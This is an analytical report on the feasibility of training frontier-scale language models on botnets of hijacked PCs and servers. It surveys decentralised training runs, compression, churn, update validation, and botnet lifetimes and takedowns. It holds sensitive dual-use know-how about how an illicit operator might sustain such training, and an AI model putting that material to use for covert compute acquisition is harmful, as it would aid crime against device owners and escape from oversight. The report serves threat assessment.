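Methods for compressing gradients work badly on activations. An error in a gradient affects one update and can be corrected by later ones, but an error in an activation carries through the layers that follow. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Subspace Networks* that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Training failed when they tried to make activations 100 times smaller by keeping only the largest values or by using a standard low-rank approximation.

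Their own method, which Pluralis calls Protocol Models, changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total for every token. The researchers force all the layers to write their outputs within the same small subspace, so that 40 coordinates are enough to describe a list of 4,096 numbers. The running total also contains information about which token it is and where it stands in the text, and this part doesn't fit in the subspace. But every node can look it up in a stored table, so nobody needs to send it. If X is the list for one token, F is the part in the table and U is a matrix that describes the subspace, the sender calculates

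C = (X − F)U

and transmits only the 40 numbers in C. The receiver recovers the original exactly, as

X = CUᵀ + F.

The same compression works for the gradients sent back through the model. With it, a model with 2 billion parameters processed 592 tokens per second over links of 80 megabits per second, compared with 603 over data-centre links of 100 gigabits per second. Without compression, it processed only 36 over the slow links. In another test, a model with 8 billion parameters trained as fast on chips across three continents as at a single site, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

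This method limits the outputs that the model's layers can produce. Avraham and colleagues' model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, where an unrestricted version would have about 12 billion. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that the restriction does little harm, because ordinary models drift towards such a subspace during training anyway, and their restricted models learned as well as normal ones. That is good evidence for models of this size, but we don't know whether it holds for one nearly 80 times larger.

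Even when the model is split, nodes that hold the same layers still have to average their parameters to keep their copies in agreement. One layer of the Agora model has about 310 million parameters, or 10 gigabits, which would take nearly a minute to send at 200 megabits per second. Avraham and colleagues have the nodes average only 5% of their parameters at a time, once every 20 updates, while training continues, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 updates. Averaging parameters works better here than averaging gradients, because parameters change slowly and a value that arrives late is still nearly right.

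Even with all these savings, a node needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second, and latency of no more than 80 milliseconds to join. Exchanges failed more often when the researchers tested links of 50 and 100 megabits per second. The RTX 3060 cards in the hypothetical botnet have at most 12 gigabytes of memory, so none would have qualified.

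### DeepSeek-V3 again, with the savings

The two simplest remedies greatly reduce the communication time in Epoch AI's example. Taking 500 local steps between exchanges reduces the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. Writing each number in 4 bits instead of 32 shortens each exchange from 8 days to 1.

| Method | Time per exchange | Exchanges | Total communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 8 days | 235,000 | 5,000 years |
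| 500 local steps | 8 days | 470 | 10 years |
| 500 local steps and 4-bit numbers | 1 day | 470 | 1.3 years |

A little over a year is a best-case estimate. It assumes that the two savings multiply to reduce communication by a factor of 4,000, and it ignores any loss of quality, which the developer would have to make up with further training. The first assumption has some support, because Streaming DiLoCo combined 4-bit numbers with 100 local steps and did well, but with two copies of the model rather than thousands. If 100,000 nodes shared DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens, each would get about 630 tokens per step. That is less than one of the 1,024-token passages in the original DiLoCo experiments, and hundreds of steps based on so little text would probably make the copies diverge widely.

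The calculation also assumes that every node can hold the whole model, which no home computer can. A single copy would have to be split across about 450 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Each card would then average only its own 1.5 billion parameters, which would take 27 minutes at full precision instead of 8 days, but it would also have to send activations constantly.

Dividing DeepSeek-V3 by layers isn't enough, however. It has 61 layers, and training an average one takes about 176 gigabytes of memory, so each layer would have to be spread over at least eight cards. The natural way to do this is to divide up the layer's "experts", which are blocks that each process only some of the tokens. Each token then has to be sent to the machines that hold its experts, and the results have to be sent back, in layer after layer. DeepSeek's engineers did this inside a data centre, and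 even there they limited how many servers a token could be sent to, to save bandwidth.

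## How far has training over the internet got?

Several companies have trained language models over the internet on machines that many people and firms lent or rented to them. A botnet operator would have weaker machines and no help from their owners, so the results of these lawful runs are roughly the best an operator could hope for.

### The largest finished runs

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using about 6×10^22 FLOP. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes a network of up to 14 nodes at a time, each a server with eight H100s. Thirty organisations and individuals on three continents supplied the nodes. Using DiLoCo, the nodes trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 1 to 7 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates over links of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. They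 spent 96% of their time computing when all of them were in the United States, and 83% when they were spread across continents.

Nous Research trained Consilience 40B, which is four times larger, on 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 2.9×10^23 FLOP. The company's *Democratizing AI* presents Psyche, the network used for the training, as a way to use the "enormous amounts of computing power" that sit idle around the world. But only approved participants could join the training run, and each needed a data-centre server to hold the whole model.

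Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026, still appears to be the largest finished run by compute, at 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, the generation of Nvidia accelerators after the H100 (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). An average of 17 participants contributed to each update, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, compressed their updates 146-fold and exchanged them in about 70 seconds, so the accelerators spent 94.5% of their time computing.

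Lidin and colleagues say that this worked over links of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, not far from a good home connection. Their other figures suggest faster links. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and with 20 participants each has to download 19 of them, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The reported 70 seconds would fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which are eight times larger. Even at the slower speeds, the accelerators would have been busy for more than half the time. Memory is the bigger obstacle for home computers, because training a full copy of this model takes about 1.2 terabytes.

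The three models differ greatly in quality. Lidin and colleagues gave them the same tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, INTELLECT-1 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. Using a little over half the compute, Covenant-72B roughly matched a model of its own size that was almost three years old. Lidin and colleagues think that differences in the training data and recipe explain most of the gaps between their model and those trained in data centres, so the scores can't be used to measure how much training over the internet reduces quality.

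### Runs on consumer graphics cards

Pluralis has come closest to training on the kind of hardware a botnet might contain. After testing its 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model across three continents in 2025, the company opened a run called Node0 to volunteers. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that 303 participants contributed more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards, many of them on connections slower than 100 megabits per second. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on about 36 billion tokens in just over three weeks.

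This comes to only 1.6×10^21 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the lowest level of training compute. Three H100s in a data centre could have done the same work in the same time. The cards may not all have been connected at once, but the run clearly wasted much of their computing power. Exchanges often failed, and some nodes averaged their results with only 10% of their peers. Snewin writes that such training has "a long way to go" before it can compete with data centres.

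Pluralis did much better with its next run, Pluralis-8B, in May and June 2026. Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 3.08×10^22 FLOP. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a data centre would. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. Even so, 27 H100s running at a third of their peak speed would have done the same training in the same time.

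Most of the contributors' cards were consumer models, but many of the machines they ran in were not home computers. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a gaming PC, and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. The L40S, a data-centre card, was in 22% of the nodes, and professional workstation cards were in another 23%. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says that its runs combine graphics cards in people's homes with machines from cloud companies and rental marketplaces.

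Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. It ran every machine holding the first and last layers of Pluralis-8B, and these machines made up 30% of the network's computing power. It also ran about four of the 15 or so machines in each of the five groups holding the layers in between. If those four were of average speed, the company provided about half of the total computing power.

### Larger models, but shorter runs

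Some projects since Covenant-72B have trained models with more parameters, but they used much less compute. In 2026 the company Macrocosmos began training Orion-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters. Cruz's *Orion-100B* calls it the largest run of its kind, but the company stopped it after about two days because of the cost. By then it had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B was trained on. At Orion's speed of 9,000 tokens per second, processing as many tokens as Covenant-72B did would take almost four years.

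The run was a fairly successful test of the system. The network split the model across single A100s, older data-centre accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Its 48 accelerators were in five American data centres. While training, they ran at about 65% of the speed they would have reached in a single data centre, but they also spent 18% of their time synchronising, so overall the system was a little over half as fast.

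Two other projects sound larger. 0G, a company that sells decentralised AI services, promotes a method called DiLoCoX that it says can train a model with 107 billion parameters. However, it describes DiLoCoX as a framework and credits Covenant with the finished model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) covers a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that produced Covenant-72B. The amount of training would matter just as much as the model's size, as Orion-100B shows.

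The table lists the runs in order of compute. Where the developers did not publish a total, the figure is an estimate that assumes six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | What each participant supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | at least eight B200s |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | enough memory for the whole model |
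| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | eight H100s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1×10^22 | one card with at least 24 GB |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9×10^21 | one graphics card or accelerator |
| Node0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6×10^21 | consumer-grade cards |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7×10^20 | one A100 |

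The top three runs all relied on participants with data-centre hardware. Cruz, whose company competes with Covenant AI, points out that a Covenant participant's eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent, so almost nobody could join the network, even though it was open to everyone in principle. Based on the Covenant paper's figures, each participant did about as much useful work as 500 RTX 3060 gaming cards running at a third of their peak speed. No run that depended mainly on consumer cards has reached 10^23 FLOP.

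### What extra nodes cost

Even if communication took no time, training with DiLoCo on many nodes would produce a worse model than training on one with the same compute. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this penalty by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies. They then fitted a formula to the loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text:

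loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116,

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies.

Going from one copy to eight raises the loss by 2.4%, because 8^0.0116 ≈ 1.024. Loss falls very slowly as models grow, so a developer would need a model about 1.28 times as large to make up for this. Charles and colleagues trained each model on tokens in proportion to its size, so the larger model would also need 1.28 times as many tokens. Together, these increases would multiply the compute by 1.28 × 1.28, or about 1.6. Epoch AI interprets the same results as a factor of 1.5, which is equivalent to losing a third of the compute.

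Epoch AI then extends this to a network of 10,000 nodes. If each eightfold increase in nodes costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for 10,000 nodes, which is 8^4.43, would be

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6.

A network of that size would need six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

This figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates from eight nodes to 10,000 and assumes the same pattern holds throughout. Small differences in the starting point also change it a lot. The fitted formula gives a penalty of almost 9 at 10,000 nodes instead of 6. Using only the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the largest that Charles and colleagues tested with eight copies, gives less than 4.

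The penalty may be smaller for larger models. Training with eight copies raised the loss by 3.9% compared with ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but by only 1.1% at 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger models did slightly better than with ordinary training. However, the penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. With four copies, the loss was about 0.3% higher than in ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, and the gap was no smaller at 4 billion or 10 billion. Charles and colleagues predicted the best settings for those two models instead of searching for them, which may have made the results worse.

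On the other hand, thousands of nodes could cause problems that don't appear with eight. The same study found that the best batch size grows more slowly than the number of copies. By its formula, 10,000 copies should share a batch only 23 times larger than a single copy would use, so each would get less than a four-hundredth as much text per step as a copy training alone, the same problem as in the DeepSeek-V3 example. Avraham and colleagues ran into a related limit with far fewer machines. The 16 nodes holding the last layers of Pluralis-8B were slowing down the whole network, but the researchers decided against adding more because they expected the copies to drift apart and the model to learn more slowly, which would have outweighed the extra speed.

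### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet is probably feasible at the scale of the most advanced models, but that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather enough compute to catch up this decade.

The technical half of this argument starts from INTELLECT-1, which used only two of the available ways to reduce communication. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and only a quarter of them, would make each message eight times smaller, so the same links could handle a model eight times larger. A larger model also needs proportionally more tokens, so the run would use about 64 times as much compute. Overlapping communication with computation might double the model's size again, which would quadruple the compute. Together, these steps would raise training compute from 6×10^22 to about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which is close to GPT-4's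 but less than a thirtieth of Grok 4's. This estimate assumes links as fast as those between INTELLECT-1's servers, which were at least eight times faster than a typical home upload connection.

Compute is the harder problem. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, but at those rates the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years, in the middle of 2031.

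Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last. It counts AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s worldwide, but a volunteer or commercial network could attract only some of them. To judge how many, it looked at Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home's peak computing power would be enough for a GPT-4-scale run. The computers that maintain Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, enough to build a data centre capable of a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than they were in 2025.

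Epoch AI suggests that this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. That seems too long, because at 20-fold a year a run would become 5,000 times larger in less than three years. That increase would bring the largest runs to about 3×10^27 FLOP, which the leading models would pass in little more than a year if their training compute kept growing fivefold annually from Grok 4's level. The conclusion that internet training won't catch up this decade is therefore stronger than Epoch AI's timetable implies.

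Growth has also slowed. Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the growth in compute used to train the leading models. The later runs by Pluralis and Macrocosmos were all smaller.

The networks may also be further behind than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated the effective throughput of Covenant AI's network at 9×10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site. But the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply an average of only 7×10^16 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 200 H100s running at a third of their peak. That would make the gap more than 4,000-fold.

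### The case for faster progress

The developers of these networks are more optimistic. In 2024 Pluralis argued that collaborative training was closer than most people understood, mainly because a model split across many machines can grow as more join. Cruz makes the same case and expects this approach to become cheaper than data centres, partly because it can use older chips and rented machines that their owners may reclaim at short notice.

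They have some evidence on their side. Pluralis-8B ran about ten times faster than Node0 had eight months earlier. Would-be contributors tried to join Pluralis-8B from 612 internet addresses, though the network had room for only 60 at once. Communication has also become faster. An exchange took about 8 minutes for INTELLECT-1 at its peak size and 70 seconds for Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger.

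But these companies have money at stake. Pluralis has raised $7.6 million in venture funding (Fortune, 2025), and Covenant-72B and Orion-100B were both trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people who contribute computing power. Most of the published results come from the developers themselves, who can choose flattering comparisons. For instance, Avraham and colleagues compared how well Pluralis-8B learned with a data-centre run that used the same compressed design. This fairly measures the effect of unreliable machines, but it can't show whether the compression did any harm.

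Google has less reason to exaggerate what home computers can do. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation, which makes every site wait for the others. It doesn't mean that the system was faster than a single data centre.

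The older versions of DiLoCo also made every group of machines wait for the slowest one. In the new version, each group trains at its own pace and sends parts of its model to a central computer, which combines whatever has arrived and sends back the result. A group that fails can rejoin later. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) that eight such groups matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year. Eight groups kept 88% of the system's capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure.

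Tolerance for failures would help anyone whose machines join and leave during training. In another experiment, the researchers started with four groups and added twelve more at intervals. Training took 38% less time, with no clear loss of quality. But all of these groups consisted of Google's own AI chips. Even in a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, 14 times a typical home upload speed. Google's work therefore makes it much easier to combine distant data centres, but does little for a network of household devices.

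## What changes when the machines are hijacked?

There is no public case of anyone training a large model on a botnet, so the effects of using hijacked machines, rather than machines used with their owners' consent, are partly inferred. The best evidence comes from experiments on training with unreliable machines and from measurements of botnets used for other purposes.

### Machines that come and go

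The graphics cards in the hypothetical botnet of gaming PCs have 12 gigabytes of memory each, so one copy of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 900 of them. If those 900 worked as a fixed group and each stayed for 41 hours on average, one would drop out about every three minutes and stop the rest.

SWARM avoids this because several machines hold each set of layers, so the rest of the group can take over when one disconnects. A machine that joins a group downloads the current parameters and the optimiser's running averages from its existing members. Training can continue as long as every group has at least one working machine.

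Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model for about four weeks on 400 cloud accelerators that the cloud company could take back at any moment. The model learned about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. They then simulated training through 32 hours of the machine arrivals and departures they had recorded. Overall, training ran at 95.8% of the best possible speed when machines could move to a busier group every five minutes, and at 82.7% when they couldn't. Without regrouping, the speed had fallen to 45% by the last hour.

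However, their model had only three groups of layers, each with more than 100 machines. In the simulations, speed fell as the number of groups rose. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 900 groups. If each gaming PC were available for four hours a day, each group would have only about 19 cards online at a time.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, the central computer needs an update from only one group of chips to proceed, though it waits briefly for others. A group that returns after a failure copies the current state from another. Google's simulations assumed one failure per chip per year, which means a failure every 13 seconds in a system of 2.4 million chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that dividing such a system into eight groups still kept 80% of its capacity doing useful work, compared with 40% for ordinary training.

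Botnets lose machines much faster than that. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) tracked Hajime and Mozi, two botnets of routers, cameras and similar devices, for eight months. Half of Hajime's bots disappeared within 5.6 hours and half of Mozi's within 7.3 hours. Some bots stayed much longer, which raised the averages to 97 and 41 hours. On a typical day, 44% of Hajime's bots and 47% of Mozi's were new.

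Most of this turnover came from devices restarting and reappearing under a new identity, so the botnets were more stable than these figures suggest. But a restart still interrupts training, because it wipes the device's working memory.

Other botnets keep their devices longer. A device stayed in Raptor Train for about 17 days on average, according to Lumen. Lumen's *The darkside of themoon* reports that 30% of infections in Faceless, a criminal proxy service, lasted more than 50 days and about 15% lasted 48 hours or less. The table shows how often a network of 100,000 machines would lose one at each rate.

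| Source of the rate | Average stay | One departure every |
|---|---|---|
| Google's simulated chips | 1 year | 5 minutes |
| Raptor Train | 17 days | 15 seconds |
| Hajime | 97 hours | 3.5 seconds |
| Mozi | 41 hours | 1.5 seconds |

The Pluralis-8B training run, which used machines from willing participants, has already coped with turnover like Hajime's. Machines left the run 607 times in 40 days. If its 60 places for outside contributors were always full and accounted for all the departures, the average stay was about four days. But Pluralis itself ran the machines holding the model's first and last layers, and a botnet operator might not have any machines that reliable.

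Gaming PCs would probably come and go more often than routers, because people switch them off. Each time a PC returned, it would have to download the parameters and running averages for its share of the model. A 12-gigabyte card can train about 750 million parameters, which would make the download 9 gigabytes. Sending that much takes 20 minutes at a typical home upload speed. Several machines could share the job, but it would still take up a total of 20 minutes of their upload time, which is the network's scarcest resource. If a PC were available for a single four-hour stretch each day, that upload time would equal a twelfth of its time online. If it were available for four separate hours, the total would equal a third.

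Losing many machines at once threatens a training run more than losing them one by one. Faceless gathered several thousand devices from one internet provider's network and lost control of them all 23 days later. If a run lost every machine holding a group of layers this way, it would have to go back to an earlier saved copy. Rival criminals can also take devices, though how often varies. Several botnets competed for Kimwolf's devices, while Böck and colleagues found only 611 possible takeovers between Hajime and Mozi in eight months.

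Turnover therefore looks manageable for a network with plenty of spare machines, though it would slow training substantially. It would be much harder to manage for a very large model divided into hundreds of pieces.

### Owners who notice

A device that relays someone else's traffic does little computing, but training would keep its processor close to full load for weeks. There seem to be no published measurements of how owners react to this, so what follows is inferred from how the hardware behaves.

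An RTX 3060 is rated to draw about 170 watts. Running it continuously would use about 120 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $20 at an assumed price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Four hours a day would cost about $3.50, which few people would notice on a bill. They would more likely notice the fans running and the room getting warmer while nobody was using the computer. Training would also fill most of the card's memory, so a game started during training might stutter or fail to load.

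The internet connection would also slow down. Uploading constantly at 60 megabits per second sends about 650 gigabytes a day and leaves little capacity for video calls. Even that would be too slow for a T4, a modest data-centre accelerator, which in SWARM's tests needed about 320 megabits per second of upload capacity to work at full speed, even with compressed data. Traffic on this scale is also visible from outside the home. Lumen advises companies worried about botnets like Raptor Train to look for large transfers leaving their networks, even when the destination is nearby.

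*An Automated and Comprehensive Framework for IoT Botnet Detection and Analysis (IoT-BDA)* (2021) points out that an infection may go unnoticed on small connected devices, many of which can't run ordinary security software. A PC with a good graphics card can run such software, and its owner probably cares how well the card performs.

An owner who cleans or replaces a computer removes only one node, so at first the effect would be the same as higher turnover. The greater risk for the operator is that an owner hands the machine to a specialist. Researchers obtain botnet software partly by examining infected devices, and a program that trains a neural network would be an unusual find. Heavy load could therefore shorten the life of the whole botnet.

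### Updates that nobody can trust

Averaging works only if the updates are genuine. If 20 nodes each send an update and one update is 1,000 times too large, the average moves the model about 50 times as far as a normal update would, in the bad update's direction. Every node then copies the result.

Open networks already face this problem because anyone can join them. Covenant-72B used a checking system called Gauntlet, in which a trusted machine called a validator tests some of the updates in each round. It applies them to the model and measures whether the model's error on a small sample of text goes down. The validator keeps a running score for each participant, so one lucky or unlucky test has little effect. It also runs quicker checks on everyone, such as whether they are working from the current version of the model.

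Gauntlet can also catch participants who copy someone else's work. Each participant trains on assigned text, so an honest participant's update should improve the model more on that text than on random text. If it improves the model more on the random text, the participant gets a negative score. The network also rescales updates so that no single one can dominate the average.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports an earlier test of Gauntlet, which ran for 20,000 rounds on a 1.2-billion-parameter model and used only the 15 best-scoring participants in each round. In separate simulations, participants who trained on more data earned higher ratings, and those who strayed from the shared version of the model lost influence.

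The tests take fairly little computing, because measuring the error needs about a third as much per token as training does and the samples are small. Discarding work wastes more computing. According to Lidin and colleagues, an average of 24.4 participants were active in each round of the Covenant-72B run, but the network used updates from only 16.9 of them, so almost a third of the submissions were wasted. Not all of these were bad, because the network accepted at most 20 per round and kept spare participants to replace any that left.

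Covenant's participants earned money for their work, which gave them a reason to cheat. In a botnet, the hijacked PCs would run the operator's program, and most owners wouldn't know there was anything to falsify. But anyone who did interfere would probably be trying to do damage.

Investigators have infiltrated botnets before. Böck and colleagues worked out how Hajime's and Mozi's bots communicate, then posed as bots to map both networks. CrowdStrike fed false information to machines infected with Sality. None of these botnets was training a model, but a similar approach could probably deliver false training updates.

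Gauntlet would be hard to extend to a network of this kind. If a validator could test 100 machines per round and the hypothetical botnet had about 16,700 cards online, the validator would test each card once every 167 rounds. With rounds as long as Covenant-72B's, that is once every two and a half days, and most of the PCs would have been switched off at least once in that time.

The test also requires an update to the whole model, which a gaming card can't produce. If each card holds only a few layers or part of one, the obvious way to check its work is to repeat it on another machine and compare the answers. Repeating a tenth of the work would increase the total computing by about 10%, and repeating all of it would double the total.

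Newer methods are meant to replace this repetition with a proof. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), a program running beside the training job produces a record that an outsider can check with little computation, while trusting only some simple hashing steps, which compute short fingerprints of data. The method is designed to work even if a cheater controls the training program, its data, memory and storage as an ordinary user. The owner of a hijacked PC has administrator rights and can also open the case, so the guarantee may not apply to hijacked machines.

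False updates therefore waste computing power more than they prevent training. A botnet that wasted as much work as Covenant-72B's network would need about 1.4 times as much computing power for the same training, on top of the efficiency penalty for using many nodes.

### A model on other people's computers

Companies normally guard the parameters of an unreleased model closely. A botnet would store its model's parameters on the victims' machines. Methods like DiLoCo put a complete copy on every node, so investigators who seized a single machine could recover the whole model as it stood at that point in training.

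Splitting the model across machines gives it only limited protection. A card holding a 900th of DeepSeek-V3 would be useless on its own, but SWARM sends the current parameters to any newcomer that joins a group. An investigator who could pose as a bot might therefore collect the pieces one group at a time. This is an inference from SWARM's design, and a botnet operator might restrict which machines can download which pieces.

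Training data would be exposed as well. Participants in the Covenant-72B run downloaded their training text in advance and stored their updates with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, where the others could fetch them. An illicit run that used commercial storage this way would give investigators a company to serve with a court order.

Exposure of the model wouldn't stop the training, because the operator would still have the model after others copied it. An operator who planned to publish it would lose nothing. But exposure could nearly ruin the plans of an operator who wanted to sell access to the model or keep its existence secret, because police, security companies and rival criminals could all get copies.

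### How long botnets last

Some botnets have operated for much longer than a training run takes. The KV botnet, which Chinese state hackers used, was active from at least February 2022 until the United States disrupted it in December 2023, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). Raptor Train lasted from May 2020 to September 2024. Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and Kimwolf in October 2025, according to Krebs on Security, and authorities disrupted both in March 2026.

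| Botnet | Main use | Time before disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Sality | spreading other malicious software | 23 years |
| Raptor Train | state espionage | 4 years 4 months |
| KV | state espionage | at least 22 months |
| Aisuru | flooding attacks | about 16 months |
| Kimwolf | flooding attacks and proxies | 5 months |

If communication took no time, the hypothetical botnet of gaming PCs would need 8 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, 9 months to match DeepSeek-V3's training compute and 5 years to match GPT-4's. Every botnet in the table lasted at least 8 days, all but Kimwolf lasted at least 9 months, and only Sality lasted more than 5 years. Real training runs would take much longer.

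The botnets that survived longest also put little strain on their devices. Aisuru and Kimwolf, whose record-breaking attacks drew a great deal of attention, lasted a much shorter time. Five cases can't prove that being less conspicuous helped the others last, but a botnet running its processors at full load for months would probably be relatively conspicuous.

A botnet can also shrink and still survive. Raptor Train infected more than 200,000 devices over its lifetime, but Lumen counted about 60,000 at once at its peak in June 2023 and about 30,000 in August 2024. Its peak computing power was therefore closer to that of two H100s than to the six calculated from the lifetime total. Sality had shrunk far more by the time it was disrupted.

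A botnet can keep running for a year or more after researchers discover it, and a short training run could finish in that time. Lumen's researchers began investigating Raptor Train in mid-2023, more than a year before the authorities disrupted it. They also tracked the network behind QScan and QTRouter, two Chinese espionage systems, for a year before American authorities acted against it around the start of September 2026.

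### What a takedown would do to a run

Most takedowns target the servers that control a botnet. SecurityWeek's *US Disrupts ‘Raptor Train’ Botnet of Chinese APT Flax Typhoon* reports that American authorities took control of Raptor Train's infrastructure and used it to send commands that disabled the malicious software on victims' devices. The operators tried and failed to stop them with a flooding attack. The U.S. Justice Department and its partners seized internet domains and virtual servers in the operation against Aisuru and Kimwolf.

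Authorities can also remove malicious software from hijacked servers, which are more likely than home computers to contain accelerators. Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* that in November 2026, American authorities removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers.

A training run would probably stop as soon as it lost its controlling servers, which is why Google runs the central computer of Decoupled DiLoCo on very stable machines. Without that computer, groups of machines that hold the whole model could keep training separately for a while, but their copies would diverge. A home PC with a small piece of the model couldn't do anything useful alone.

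A network without a central server is harder to dismantle. Machines in the Sality botnet passed commands to one another using lists of other infected machines. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* explains that CrowdStrike inserted false entries into these lists until the machines lost touch with one another and with the operator. CrowdStrike called this operation the most complex takeover it had carried out. The same tactic would be especially damaging to a model split across machines, since each machine needs the results from the preceding layers.

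Internet providers could also cut off much of a botnet if its devices were concentrated in a few networks. Böck and colleagues found that ten providers could have taken down about four-fifths of the Mozi botnet, even though it had no central server.

The operator's losses would depend on what had been saved elsewhere. A full saved state of DeepSeek-V3, including the optimiser's averages, takes about 8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. An operator with a recent copy would lose only the training done since it was made. If the only copies were on the victims' machines or the seized servers, the operator would lose the whole run, and investigators might have the model.

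Even with a saved copy, the operators would need a new set of machines to continue. Many devices stay infected after a takedown. Shadowserver's *Raptor Train Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2025) covered devices that still appeared infected in summer 2025, nine months after the disruption. But the old operators don't necessarily regain control of these devices, and the authorities usually try to warn the owners.

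Espionage botnets have recovered from this kind of loss. Uren notes that JDY, a sister network of KV, more than doubled in size after KV's disruption. But JDY is still small, and a spy can use a relay network while it is being rebuilt. A training run with a tenth of its former machines would take at least ten times as long, and the remaining machines might not have enough memory to hold the model. A takedown would therefore seriously delay the training of a small model with a recent saved copy, but would probably end a run that needed a very large botnet for years.

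## What do criminals do with stolen computing power?

Criminals have controlled large numbers of other people's machines for decades, so what they do with them is some evidence of what stolen computing power is good for. Apart from attacks and spying, they mostly use it to mine cryptocurrency, run or resell other people's AI models, and relay internet traffic. Unlike training an advanced AI model, these jobs don't require machines to wait for each other.

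### Mining cryptocurrency

Cryptojacking means using someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Miners compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, and many join a pool, which divides up the guessing and pays each machine for the work it does. A hijacked machine can therefore start earning almost at once. If its owner switches it off, the criminals lose only that machine's income.

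Some of the machines that criminals use to mine cryptocurrency were set up for AI. In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs described PoeLLM, a botnet that had taken over more than 3,400 servers since April (Kapko, 2026, *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*). Most of the victims appeared to run open-source AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. LiteLLM passes requests to AI models, which usually run elsewhere, while Ollama runs open-weight models on the server itself. The operator installed mining software on the infected servers and used them to search the internet for more machines to infect.

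So far, Black Lotus Labs has confirmed only that the operator uses the victims' servers for mining and scanning, and it is still investigating other possible uses. Ryan English, an engineer there, told Kapko that the malware could let the operator abuse AI models on those servers, and called the botnet "a private army of AI-enabled proxies". Such abuse would involve using finished models, which takes far less computing than training new ones.

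Intruders also chose cryptocurrency mining in June 2026, when they broke into a cloud server that connected its owner to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted AI models. The security company Darktrace saw the server download mining software and contact a mining network, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026).

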